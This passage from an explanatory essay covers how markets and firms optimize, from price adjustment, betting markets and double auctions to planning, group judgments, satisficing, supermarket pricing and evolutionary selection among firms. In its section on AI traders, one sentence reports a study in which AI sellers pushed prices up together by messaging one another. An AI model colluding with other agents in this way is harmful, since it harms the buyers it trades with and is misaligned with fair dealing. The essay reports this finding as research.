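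Nan and colleagues proved that such errors stay small if the steps are small. Prices approach equilibrium exponentially fast until they are within a certain distance of it, and that distance shrinks towards zero as the step does. The proof requires each good's starting price to be at or above a floor, which depends on the smallest budget, the number of goods and how highly buyers value that good compared with their favourite. It also requires the step to be smaller than the lowest floor divided by twice the number of goods. In the example, the floor is 0.125, so the step must be below about 0.031. In simulations, including one that used film ratings as buyers' valuations, larger steps brought prices close to equilibrium sooner but left a larger final error.

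Kenneth Arrow and colleagues proved in 1959 that a continuous version of price adjustment converges to equilibrium if raising the price of one good never reduces demand for another. But the economist Herbert Scarf found markets in which prices cycle and never reach it, including some where people want goods only in fixed combinations, like left and right shoes.

It is also unclear who the auctioneer is. Avigdor-Elgrabli and colleagues point out that the sellers' own incentives don't explain why they would change prices by this rule. They add that modern economists regard price adjustment as a model of a centrally planned economy, and as a method of computation more than a spontaneous market process. So the mathematics shows that excess demand contains enough information to guide prices to an optimum, but not that traders who set their own prices use it this way.

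### A betting market that learns

Price adjustment is mostly control, since the auctioneer corrects a single set of prices. A betting market can improve by selection, as money moves from people who predict badly to people who predict well. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) showed that, under certain assumptions, the market learns as well as an ideal statistician would.

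In a simple betting market, each share pays £1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Two bettors have £50 each. The first thinks the event has an 80 per cent chance of happening, and the second thinks 40 per cent. Both use the Kelly rule, staking the fraction of their wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. When everyone bets this way, the price that balances the bets is the average belief weighted by wealth, here £0.60. The first bettor stakes £25 on the event and the second stakes £16.67 against it.

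If the event happens, the first bettor ends up with £66.67 and the second with £33.33. When they bet on the next event of the same kind, the first bettor's belief has twice the weight of the second's, and the price is 0.667. If the event doesn't happen, they end up with £25 and £75, and the next price is 0.5.

Neither bettor has learned anything, but the price has moved exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes for someone who initially thought the two were equally likely to be right. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated the process with 100 bettors with fixed opinions. After an event happened in 10 of 15 rounds, the spread of wealth across opinions matched the probabilities a Bayesian would have assigned to those opinions.

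They also proved a limit on how far the market can fall behind any bettor, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. The score for the market or a bettor is the sum of −ln(probability given to what happened) over all events, so lower is better. The market's score never exceeds a bettor's by more than ln(1/*w*), where *w* is the bettor's starting share of the wealth. Both bettors here started with half, so the market's score can never exceed the better bettor's by more than 0.69. After the first event, the market's score is 0.51 and the first bettor's is 0.22.

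This guarantee only compares the market with its own members. The price in the example must lie between 0.4 and 0.8, so if the event happens one time in ten, the market will settle near 0.4 and stay wrong.

The result also assumes that whoever runs the market takes no profit. *Online Learning in Betting Markets* (Zhu, Soen and colleagues, 2024) studies bookmakers who do. If a bookmaker thinks the chance is 0.7, the bettors' average is 0.6, and the prices of the two sides must add up to £1, the bookmaker can expect a profit only by setting a price between the two beliefs. Bookmakers who can charge more than £1 for the pair profit from disagreement among bettors. In one example, the bookmaker and the average bettor both think the chance is 0.5, but the bettors are split into two camps, and the most profitable price for each side is between 63p and 71p, which is a poor guide to what either the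 bookmaker or the bettors believe.

### Traders who bid at random

Most financial exchanges use a *double auction*, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an ask. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith showed that people trading this way quickly find the equilibrium price, although each knows only their own valuation or cost. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), by Struski, Swistak and colleagues, reprints results from one of Smith's markets, where the equilibrium price was $2.00. The average price rose from $1.80 in the first round to $2.03 in the fifth, and the typical distance of prices from equilibrium fell from 11.8 to 3.5 per cent of the equilibrium price.

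A theoretical explanation came much later, in *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets* (2026), which its authors believe is the first. It proves that any prices and allocations that repeated double auctions keep returning to are equilibria, though some of these equilibria may involve transfers of wealth between traders. The proof does not show that prices settle on one equilibrium, and it assumes that traders bid what goods are worth to them, whereas real buyers often bid less.

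Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, asked how much of Smith's result depends on the traders' intelligence. They replaced the people with programs that made random bids and offers. The only restriction, which they called a budget constraint, was that no buyer could pay more than the good was worth to them and no seller could accept less than their cost. Allocative efficiency, the gains from trade achieved as a share of the largest possible, rose to nearly 100 per cent. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure.

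The random bids carry information because no buyer can bid more than the good is worth to them. A buyer who values the good at £90 bids at random between £0 and £90 and averages £45, while one who values it at £30 averages £15. The first buyer is therefore much more likely to make the highest bid, and for the same reason low-cost sellers tend to make the lowest asks. The auction finds good matches by repeatedly picking the highest bid and the lowest ask.

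LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008), in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, found that efficiency depends heavily on whether traders can quote repeatedly. In Gode and Sunder's auction, each trade cancelled all the outstanding bids and asks, and everyone still in the market then drew a new random price. Gode and Sunder had described the cancellation rule as a simplification. LiCalzi and colleagues ran 500 simulated markets of 200 traders with this rule and 500 without it. Mean efficiency was 0.910 when traders redrew their quotes after each trade and 0.497 when each trader had only one quote.

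Nearly all of the loss in the second case came from profitable trades that never happened, because a trader who drew a bad price could not draw another. Increasing the number of traders from 40 to 1,000 raised efficiency from 0.735 to 0.949 with redrawing, but only from 0.441 to 0.517 without it. Cancelling the quotes after only some of the trades also worked well. LiCalzi and colleagues argued that the rules must give simple-minded traders enough attempts, but did not think they had refuted the idea that good rules can make up for such traders' limitations.

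In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat made two more damaging criticisms. The first was that prices in markets with random traders do not converge, although Gode and Sunder said they did. The median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 with random traders and 1.70 with people. It was 1.74 with programs that used past bids and trades to estimate how likely an offer was to succeed, then chose the most profitable offer. This suggests that steady prices require only a little learning.

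The second criticism concerned the budget constraint. An exchange has good reason to stop people from bidding money they don't have, but no reason to stop a buyer from bidding more than the good is worth to them. Nor could it, because it doesn't know how much the buyer values the good. Gjerstad and Shachat argued that the constraint is really a rule of behaviour, under which traders never accept a deal that leaves them worse off. Random traders without the constraint did not reach efficient outcomes, so efficiency depended on the traders' rationality after all.

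### How much comes from the rules

Both criticisms seem right to me in substance, but they leave part of the original finding intact.

 

Efficiency depends on who trades with whom, not on the price they agree on. If a buyer values a good at £10 and it costs the seller £4, the trade creates a gain of £6 whether the price is £4.50 or £9.50. A market can therefore allocate existing goods well even when prices vary wildly. It would be much worse at guiding future production, because a farmer deciding what to plant could learn little from such prices.

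In the random markets, chance generates the bids and asks, the traders refuse any that would mean trading at a loss, and the auction keeps the best bid and the best ask. Removing either the refusals or the repeated attempts makes the allocation much worse. The exchange cannot refuse losing trades for the traders, because only they know their own values and costs.

Recent experiments with AI traders test the division of labour more directly, because an experimenter can keep the traders fixed and change the rules. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four language models from 2025 the same small market under five sets of rules. Four buyers valued a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best outcome was three trades with a total gain of 120. In the call market, everyone submitted a sealed price and a central rule matched the highest bids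 with the lowest asks. In the posted markets, one side named prices and the other could accept or reject them. In bilateral bargaining, random pairs made one proposal each. The table gives the percentage of possible gains the traders achieved.

| Rules | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
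| Double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Sellers post prices | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Buyers post prices | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |

Changing the rules moves the average by 32 percentage points. Averaged over all five sets of rules, the best model beats the worst by 24 points, so rules and traders matter to a similar degree. But the effect of each depends on the other. Gemini achieved everything possible in the call market and about a third of that in the double auction, while Claude did best in the double auction.

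The rules also affected who gained. Buyers received 83.7 per cent of the gains when sellers posted the prices, but only 14.3 per cent when buyers posted them, because the side that named prices tended to be too generous. Bilateral bargaining was the least efficient market, and the pairs missed many worthwhile trades, but its prices were the closest to the competitive level. Ranking the markets by price alone would therefore have put it first.

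Struski and colleagues repeated Smith's experiment with newer models, using 11 buyers and 11 sellers over five rounds. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human pattern, with efficiency rising from 0.79 to 0.91. Efficiency ranged from 0.58 to 0.83 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.36 to 0.67 for GPT-5.4, which is more capable than the mini version. The GPT-5.4 traders mostly improved their offers one cent at a time and waited for the gap between the best bid and the best ask to close, so many rounds reached the 300-turn limit before profitable trades had happened. A longer limit might have allowed more trades.

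Gode and Sunder's random programs, which did not seek profit, came much closer to full efficiency, though in a different set-up. Holding out for another cent can make sense for one trader, but when everyone does it, they all lose trades. The experiment did not isolate the effect of model size, so it can't show that more capable models make worse markets.

Other studies differ on how closely AI traders resemble human ones. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) found that AI traders priced an asset close to its fundamental value, which is the textbook approach. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) found classic human behavioural patterns in AI traders. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) found that AI sellers can push prices up together when they can message one another.

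### Missing people and powerful ones

A market can maximise its objective and still do harm, because the objective covers only the people who trade. Suppose milling the flour keeps a neighbour awake. The neighbour is not buying anything, so their sleep does not appear in the Eisenberg–Gale sum, and the prices still settle at £9 and £11. Economists call such effects on outsiders *externalities*. In 1975, Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter proved that random trading eventually reaches an allocation that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. Their theorem explicitly assumes that there are no externalities, that traders can keep retrading, and that they never accept a loss.

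The other common assumption, that traders take prices as given, is unrealistic in a market with two buyers. If the first buyer spends £5 on each good instead of £7 on flour and £3 on rice, the price of flour falls to £7 and the price of rice rises to £13. The first buyer gets slightly less flour but much more rice, which raises their utility by about 4 per cent. The other buyer's utility falls by 8 per cent, and the total that the market is supposed to maximise also falls. The auctioneer's procedure has worked correctly, but it used false information about what the first buyer wants.

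*Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* suggests that market power matters more in practice than what traders know about one another. In its experiments, prices still converged to the competitive level when traders knew everyone's values and costs, even though that price gave them extremely unequal earnings. Giving some traders market power consistently moved prices away from that level, with or without this information.

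### Planning, and the size of the problem

If markets have these faults, a computer might find a better allocation directly. Cosma Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) examines this possibility through the work of Leonid Kantorovich, the Soviet mathematician who developed linear programming. Kantorovich's method finds the plan that produces the most valuable output from limited resources. It needs a value for every product, accurate information about what each factory can do, and a lot of computing. No mathematical technique deals well with factory managers who lie about their capacity, but Shalizi concentrates on the computing.

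The Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products in 1983. In 2012, good commercial software could solve a linear problem with that many variables in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumes one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so a planner must treat the same product in different places as different variables. Allowing for just 1,000 places gives 12 billion variables. With the best methods then known, the solving time grew roughly as the number of variables to the power 3.5, so a problem 1,000 times larger would take about 30 billion times as long, which is about a thousand years instead of one second.

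Accepting a less precise answer saves very little time, because the running time depends only weakly on precision. Computing the best prices is as hard as computing the best plan, so it does not help for planners to set prices and leave the rest to buyers and sellers. Increasing returns make the planning problem harder. For example, a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk has a large fixed cost however few passengers it carries, and no general method solves problems with such costs efficiently. These costs also undermine the theorems about the optimality of markets, and in real markets they tend to produce monopolies.

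The paper is often read as a defence of markets, but its argument applies to them too.

 

If nobody knows a fast way to compute equilibrium prices for a whole economy, then a real economy has probably not found them. Shalizi cites work by Robert Axtell showing that people trading in pairs can reach an equilibrium much faster than any known central method, but which equilibrium they reach depends on the order in which they trade.

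Shalizi credits markets with providing feedback. Producers learn what sells and what doesn't, and the effects spread through the economy without anyone keeping track of them all. In 2012 Shalizi knew of no proposed alternative that was as rich and easy to use. But this feedback reflects only demand backed by money, which Shalizi regards as an ugly choice of values. At the extreme, people starve because selling food to the rich is more "efficient". Shalizi blames this on gross inequality more than on exchange itself, and concludes that markets need a fairly equal distribution of money to work well. The Eisenberg–Gale sum supports the same conclusion, because equal budgets would give everyone equal weight.

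Some critics replied that the computer scientist Paul Cockshott had already shown central planning to be feasible. In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, Shalizi (2012) answered that Cockshott's 1990 method solves an easier problem. It adds up the resources needed for a given list of outputs, assuming one fixed way of making each product. The harder problem is deciding what to make and how to make it. Shalizi also stressed that the obstacle is one of scale, not principle, so planners will be able to solve more problems as computing power grows. The thousand-year figure applies only to the methods and machines of 2012.

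One way to make the calculation manageable is to split it into many smaller problems and solve each while largely ignoring the others. Shalizi observes that each processor solving one of these problems would look very much like a firm, and that prices would give the processors a limited way to take account of one another. Real economies already contain much planning of this kind. The economist Herbert Simon imagined a visitor from Mars whose telescope showed firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. Most of the picture would be green whether the visitor looked at the United States or the Soviet Union.

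## Firms: how they decide and which ones survive

Inside firms, the green areas of Simon's picture, managers give instructions, and most work passes from one person to the next without a price. A firm also has a budget, officers who can commit it to a plan and, usually, a stated aim of making money. It is therefore more plausibly an agent than New York's food supply is. But the stated aim is weak evidence of what a firm increases in practice, because its decisions come from committees, habits and departments with different priorities. Many economists have replied that the managers' intentions hardly matter, since competition removes firms that fail to make money.

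### Judgments that members do not share

A *group agent* is an organisation that forms its own judgments and goals, which may differ from those of its members. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses a case from legal scholarship to show how they can differ. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

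| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, but the majority views contradict one another. If the court votes only on the verdict, the defendant is not liable. If it votes separately on whether there was a contract and whether it was breached, and then applies the law, the defendant is liable, although two of the three judges disagree.

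List and Pettit give a more extreme example from an employee-owned company. Three workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker rejects a different claim, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each claim has majority support, so if the company votes on each claim separately, it will make a sacrifice that none of the workers supports.

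Changing the voting method does not remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that no method always produces complete and consistent answers if it must work for any combination of consistent opinions, give every member the same influence, and settle each question by the same rule, using only the members' opinions on that question. This is true even for two people judging two claims and whether both are true. Groups usually avoid the problem by letting some answers fix the others. For example, if a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, those decisions limit what it can consistently say about other spending in September, whatever most members then think.

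List and Pettit later argued that an organisation with such procedures can be an agent in its own right. They did not extend this to markets, because the attitudes of individual investors already account for everything a market does.

One objection is that the members can manipulate the procedure. When the court votes on the contract and the breach, Judge 1 can get the verdict they favour by pretending to think the contract was invalid. To explain the court's judgment, we would then have to know what each judge wanted, and treating the court as a single mind would hide those motives.

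*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests the theory on the US Supreme Court, whose justices publish their reasons. If the Court had a mind of its own, later judges should be able to find coherent reasons behind its decisions even when the justices' votes conflict in this way. But in these cases the Court has always followed the majority on the outcome, and legal scholars report that the rulings make confusing precedents. The paper concludes that the dilemma is a problem of institutional design and does not reveal a separate group mind. This may not apply to firms, because a chief executive, unlike the nine justices, can impose consistency.

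The argument that firms are group agents is about consistency. Even if it is right, a company can hold consistent judgments without raising its profit or anything else. To find out whether firms optimize, we have to look at how they choose and what they achieve.

### Good enough

Simon argued in the 1950s that managers can't maximise profit the way textbooks describe, because they don't know all their options and would need too much time to work out the consequences. Instead they *satisfice*. They decide what result would be good enough, look at options one at a time and take the first that meets the standard. If good options are easy to find, they raise the standard, and if not, they lower it.

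Suppose a shopkeeper is looking for a supplier, and each deal on offer is equally likely to be worth anything from £0 to £100. A shopkeeper who takes the first deal worth at least £80 will look at five on average and get one worth £90. One who holds out for £95 will look at 20 on average and get one worth £97.50. If each enquiry costs £1, the first is left with £85 and the second with £77.50. The best minimum to set is about £86, which would also leave about £86 after costs. The shopkeeper who settles for £80 loses less than a pound on average by not maximising, and doesn't need to know how the deals are distributed.

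Satisficing is still optimization by the definition used so far, because it is a case of selection, and a deal from the top fifth of the range scores at least 2.3 bits. But the search stops once a deal meets the standard, so the result depends heavily on how high the standard is.

Richard Cyert and James March extended the idea to whole organisations in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They described a firm as a coalition in which the sales department wants plenty of stock, the finance department wants little money tied up in it, and the factory wants steady work. Managers usually keep a separate target for each of these wishes, rather than combining them into one objective, and attend to whichever target they are missing. They look for new methods mainly when they miss a target, and start with small changes to what they already do. In good years, the firm accumulates unnecessary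 spending, which Cyert and March called *organisational slack*, and in bad years managers find savings there.

They tested the theory in a department store, where buyers set the regular price of many goods by dividing the cost by 0.6 and moving to the nearest price ending in 95 cents. An item that cost the store $3 would come to $5 and sell for $4.95. The rule does not depend on how customers respond to the price. A computer program that followed the store's rules predicted about 95 per cent of a sample of regular prices to the penny.

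### Prices in American supermarkets

Such a rule might still come close to the most profitable price. To find out, an economist has to estimate that price, as DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2017) did for American food shops in *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*. Their data cover weekly sales of 1,365 products in 9,415 stores from 64 chains between 2006 and 2014.

Most chains charged almost the same prices in all their stores. One typical chain often changed the price of an orange juice from week to week but kept it nearly identical across stores, although average customer income ranged from about $13,000 at some stores to $50,000 at others. For each additional $10,000 of customer income, prices rose by only 0.47 per cent across stores in the same chain, compared with 4.2 per cent across chains.

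The profit-maximising price depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which sales change when the price rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is *η*, which is a negative number, the formula is

best price = marginal cost × *η* ÷ (1 + *η*)

In a typical chain, the elasticity is about −2.2 in stores with some of the least price-sensitive customers and −2.8 in stores with some of the most sensitive. A product that costs the chain $1 should therefore sell for about $1.82 in the less sensitive stores and $1.55 in the more sensitive ones, a difference of 17 per cent. The actual difference was 0.4 per cent.

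DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated the elasticities from the price changes that each store shared with its chain's stores in other regions, because local demand is unlikely to have caused those changes. Simply comparing a store's prices with its sales could have biased the estimates, since a manager might cut a price when local demand is weak. They then scored how closely prices followed the formula, where 1 means that prices varied exactly as much as the formula implied and 0 means that they didn't respond at all. The score was 0.83 for differences between chains, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1, but only 0.09 for differences between stores in the same chain.

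Even the 0.09 is probably too high. The data record the average price customers paid over a week, and more price-sensitive customers buy more on days when a product is on offer. A store with more of these customers can therefore appear cheaper than others that post the same prices. For one grocer, DellaVigna and Gentzkow could correct for this with the company's own records, and the share of identical prices between pairs of its stores rose from 47.5 to 81.4 per cent.

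They estimated that the median chain could earn another $16.1 million a year by setting the most profitable price in each store. That is 1.6 per cent of its revenue, but roughly a tenth of its profit, because grocers have thin profit margins. The estimate assumes each store faces a fixed demand curve, so it leaves out how rivals might respond. It also relies mostly on how sales react to weekly price changes. Customers often stock up during temporary offers, which makes them look more sensitive to price than they would be if the change were permanent. Using quarterly data made the estimated losses somewhat smaller.

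Takeovers were a check on both the uniform pricing and the elasticities. When 114 stores changed owners in eight episodes, they switched sharply from the old chain's prices to the new one's, although their customers stayed much the same. Stores where sales had responded strongly to weekly price changes also saw sales respond strongly to these lasting ones.

Managers and consultants told DellaVigna and Gentzkow that chains feared looking unfair if customers noticed different prices at different stores, and that changing the system was hard to arrange inside the firm. A former executive of a national retailer described managers' attitude as "if it doesn't solve my job I don't want your science". DellaVigna and Gentzkow suspect that inertia matters more than reputation, since few shoppers would compare a store in Ohio with one in Wisconsin, and many chains already vary their petrol prices by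 location. Chains with more to gain also varied their prices more, as we would expect if changing the system has a large fixed cost. This evidence doesn't rule out the fear of looking unfair, and if that fear is justified, a chain may be losing much less than the estimate implies.

Uniform pricing also keeps prices in poor areas higher than they would be under flexible pricing, though no chain seems to have intended this. Customers there are more sensitive to price, so the most profitable prices would be lower. DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculated that customers of stores in the poorest tenth by income pay about 3.4 per cent more than they would under flexible pricing, and those in the richest tenth pay about 6.5 per cent less. The calculation leaves out how rival stores would respond and whether some stores would open or close.

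### A discount that most firms did not take

The supermarket estimates depend on a model of demand, but in a trial in Mexico, firms could see the potential gain for themselves. Gertler, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Why Small Firms Fail to Adopt Profitable Opportunities*, worked with a company that processes card payments for small businesses. The company charged merchants 3.5 or 3.75 per cent of each sale and offered a lower fee for six months. The saving was worth about 3 per cent of profits for the median firm, and firms could accept the offer by filling in a short online form.

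The idea for the trial came from a pilot in which only about 15 per cent of some 11,000 merchants accepted a smaller discount, according to Kellogg Insight's *Why Small Firms Take a Pass on Profitable Opportunities* (2025). The full trial included 33,978 firms, all from the top quarter of the company's customers by sales. A control group of 4,010 received no offer. The rest received emails and text messages offering a fee of either 3 or 2.75 per cent, with or without a deadline and a reminder.

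Among firms that received neither a deadline nor a reminder, 27.7 per cent had accepted after six months. Even among the fifth of firms with the largest sales, the figure was 29.1 per cent. The other results below show how many firms had accepted by the eighth day.

| Offer | Firms that accepted |
|---|---|
| 3 per cent fee | 25.9% |
| 2.75 per cent fee | 29.4% |
| No deadline, no reminder | 25.4% |
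| No deadline, reminder | 29.0% |
| Deadline, reminder | 29.8% |
| Deadline, reminder announced in advance | 31.8% |

A reminder raised acceptance about as much as the larger discount did, so forgetfulness was part of the problem. Announcing the reminder helped a little more. Gertler and colleagues had thought the announcement might lead owners to put off accepting, but their survey suggested that owners trusted the offer more once the company had sent the reminder as promised. A deadline raised acceptance by about two percentage points among smaller firms and made no difference among larger ones.

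Owners had some reason to distrust the offer, since the form asked for their national identification number, and an unexpected email that offers money and asks for personal details is often a fraud. The median firm in the survey also had only three employees, and most people who accepted late said they had been too busy on the first day. So the trial does not prove that two-thirds of owners acted foolishly, but it does show that a gain of 3 per cent of profits was often too small, or too doubtful, to get an owner's attention. A process that reliably maximised profit would have taken most such gains.

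Larger companies miss opportunities too. Gertler and colleagues list a study in which the ride-hailing company Lyft was forgoing $160 million a year. Expertise does not seem to always prevent such mistakes either. Armstrong and Huck (2010), in *Behavioral Economics as Applied to Firms*, describe a business that delivered bagels and doughnuts to companies. It predicted demand extremely well but apparently charged too little, even though a trained economist set its prices.

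### Survival instead of intention

The supermarket chains' average prices were close to the optimum, but their prices in individual stores were not. Managers may have worked out the right average. It is also possible that nobody did, and that chains with badly wrong averages failed to grow or went out of business.

Armen Alchian proposed this sort of explanation in 1950, during a dispute over whether economists could sensibly assume that firms maximise profit. He accepted that managers facing an uncertain future cannot maximise profit. The Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* retells his example of drivers leaving Chicago. If they choose roads at random and only one road has petrol stations, an observer can predict which road the drivers who get far will be on, without assuming that any of them knew where to find petrol.

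Alchian applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose one firm makes a product with six hours of labour and £40 of machinery, while another uses four hours and £60. At £10 an hour, each firm's cost is £100 per unit. If the wage rises to £12, their costs become £112 and £108. At a selling price of £110, the first firm loses £2 on each unit and may eventually close, while the second makes £2. If the first firm closes, the industry uses less labour per unit, as textbook theory predicts, although neither firm changed its methods.

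Alchian thought that managers copy rivals who appear to be doing well, and sometimes improve on what they copy. But his argument would hold even if managers acted at random, which makes competition among firms a clear example of an unplanned optimizer. Customers, rivals and lenders each make their own decisions, and together they favour low-cost methods, even if nobody chose those methods for their low cost.

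In a 1953 passage that Armstrong and Huck quote, Milton Friedman argued that even a firm that sets its prices by habit or chance will prosper and gain the resources to expand if its behaviour happens to match what a well-informed profit maximiser would do. Otherwise, it will lose resources and survive only with outside money. Friedman concluded that economists can treat firms *as if* they maximised profit, whatever their managers are thinking.

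Alchian's argument does not support that conclusion, because in his account any firm that makes a positive profit survives, even if it could have earned twice as much. This kind of competition is satisficing, with break-even as the standard. How close the survivors come to maximum profit depends on how far their rivals push prices down. A supermarket chain that gives up $16 million a year in profit can last indefinitely if its competitors give up similar amounts.

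### What selection needs

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed the main objections to Friedman in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They agreed that firms resemble an evolving population, but did not think this would make firms behave like maximisers. In their account, a firm's behaviour consists largely of *routines*, established ways of doing things such as hiring, pricing and producing. As profitable firms grow, their routines become more common.

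Competition can spread the best routines only if some firm already uses them. The routines must also last. If a firm chooses its price at random each month, a good month will give it money to expand, but the larger firm will be no more likely to choose well next time. Finally, profitable firms must expand, and some owners prefer to take the money out or keep the business small.

Conditions must also stay the same for long enough. If the wage in the example fell to £8 after the labour-intensive firm had closed, that firm's costs would have been £88, against £92 for the survivor. Competition only favours firms that did well under past conditions, whereas Friedman's argument depends on firms that would respond well to new ones.

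Nelson and Winter built a computer model in which firms look for better techniques only when their return on capital falls below an acceptable level. Although no firm in the model maximises anything, with suitable settings it produced growth in output, wages and capital that resembled the record of the US economy in the first half of the twentieth century. Standard theory explained the same record with maximising firms, so the record alone could not show that firms maximise.

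The process can also be very slow. Armstrong and Huck point out that failing firms often decline for years before they close. They also mention research showing that the crop rotations that transformed farming in England and France spread at about a mile a year, and that some farmers kept using ancient methods in neighbouring fields.

In markets with only a few firms, selection can even favour a firm that does not maximise profit. Armstrong and Huck note that an aggressive chief executive may have strategic benefits. Suppose two firms make the same product for £10 a unit, and the price is £100 minus £1 for every unit they make between them. If each maximises its own profit, given what the other makes, both produce 30 units and earn £900. Suppose instead that one firm has a manager who is known to insist on making 45 units. The other firm then does best by making 22.5. The price falls to £32.50,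 and the stubborn firm earns £1,012.50 while the maximiser earns £506.25. But two stubborn firms would push the price down to £10 and earn nothing, so selection would not favour stubbornness without limit.

### The Price equation

These objections concern how strongly competition favours good methods and how well firms retain them. The population geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that separates the two. For firms, let *z* be a firm's productivity, *w* the factor by which it grows, and Δ*z* the change in its own productivity. Starting with firms of equal size, the change in average productivity, weighted by size, is

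change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) ÷ average *w* + average of (*w* × Δ*z*) ÷ average *w*

The covariance measures the effect of selection, which is how far firms with above-average productivity also have above-average growth. The other part of the equation measures how firms themselves change as they grow and pass on their methods.

Take three equal firms with productivity of 90, 100 and 110.

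| Productivity | Growth factor | Distance from average productivity | Distance from average growth | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.9 | −10 | −0.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 1.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |

The covariance is the average of the last column, 0.67. Average growth is 1, so selection raises average productivity by 0.67, from 100 to 100.67. Suppose every firm also loses one point of productivity in passing on its methods, perhaps because new staff never quite learn what the old staff knew. The total change is then 0.67 − 1 = −0.33, so average productivity falls even though the most productive firm still grows fastest and the least productive still shrinks.

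The spread between firms matters as much as the losses. If productivity were 99, 100 and 101, with growth factors of 0.99, 1.00 and 1.01, the more productive firms would still always grow faster, but selection would add less than 0.01 to average productivity. This could help explain why uniform pricing has lasted in American retail. Of the 73 food, drugstore and general retail chains DellaVigna and Gentzkow examined, 59 had closely matching prices across their stores, so selection had few chains with flexible prices to act on.

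Selection also gradually removes the differences between firms that it depends on. If the original three firms keep the same growth factors and lose nothing, the average reaches 105.7 after ten rounds and 109.9 after fifty. It cannot exceed 110, the best firm's level, unless somebody invents a better method.

### Whether firms evolve

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Yudkowsky used a simpler form of the equation, with only the covariance, to argue that corporations do not evolve as organisms do. He saw inheritance as the main problem. DNA copies itself with about one error in a hundred million letters per generation, so a useful gene can last long enough for other genes to build on it. A company's character depends heavily on its senior people, who cannot be copied when it creates a spin-off. If each spin-off kept half of what made its parent different, only a sixteenth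 would remain after four generations.

In Yudkowsky's example, a gene that gives a 3 per cent advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population, but few companies have had even ten generations of descendants. He compares bankrupt companies to stars that explode soon after they form. We see fewer of these stars, but the stars that last do not pass on their longevity to new ones. Bankruptcy can therefore supply only a few bits of the information in a successful company, and human designers supply the rest, often hundreds of bits at a time.

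The three firms support that estimate. Selecting one of three equal firms, however long it takes, provides at most log₂ 3 bits of information, or about 1.6, which is far too little to specify a payroll system or a warehouse network.

But the Price equation does not require companies to produce new companies. When a firm doubles in size, that counts as growth in its methods, and a chain that opens a hundred branches copies its methods a hundred times. Such copying can be very accurate. In the supermarket study, stores that were taken over adopted their new owners' prices and range of products almost at once. Readers who replied to Yudkowsky pointed out that firms also copy ideas from rivals and pass on software and documents in digital form. One reader cited the economist Eric Beinhocker, who treats the business plan as the thing that evolves, with companies as its carriers. Another doubted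 that people copy business plans accurately enough, and a third noted that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control after decades of promotion. A firm made of AI agents could copy its staff exactly, which would remove the first of these obstacles.

Another reply was that selection can matter without building anything complicated. If a rare type of company already exists and grows much faster than the rest, one round of competition can change an industry. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, which concerns complex features that build up over many generations.

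Economists have measured how much such changes contribute to productivity growth. In *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (2001), Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan divided up the growth in productivity of American manufacturing plants between 1977 and 1987. About half came from plants that stayed open and improved, about a quarter from new plants replacing less productive ones that closed, and roughly a third from plants that improved and gained a larger share of output at the same time. These shares add up to more than the total because the movement of output towards plants that were already more productive in 1977 made a slightly negative contribution. This movement is the closest match to the covariance in Price's equation. Under another way of dividing up the growth, it contributed about a tenth.

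These figures fit Yudkowsky's view fairly well. In firms, much of the improvement appears in the part of Price's equation that was a loss in the example, because managers and engineers change their methods on purpose. People also designed the new plants, so the quarter from entry and exit is not due to blind selection alone. Competition does not remove weak producers very thoroughly, either. Chad Syverson found that, within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a plant near the top typically makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom.

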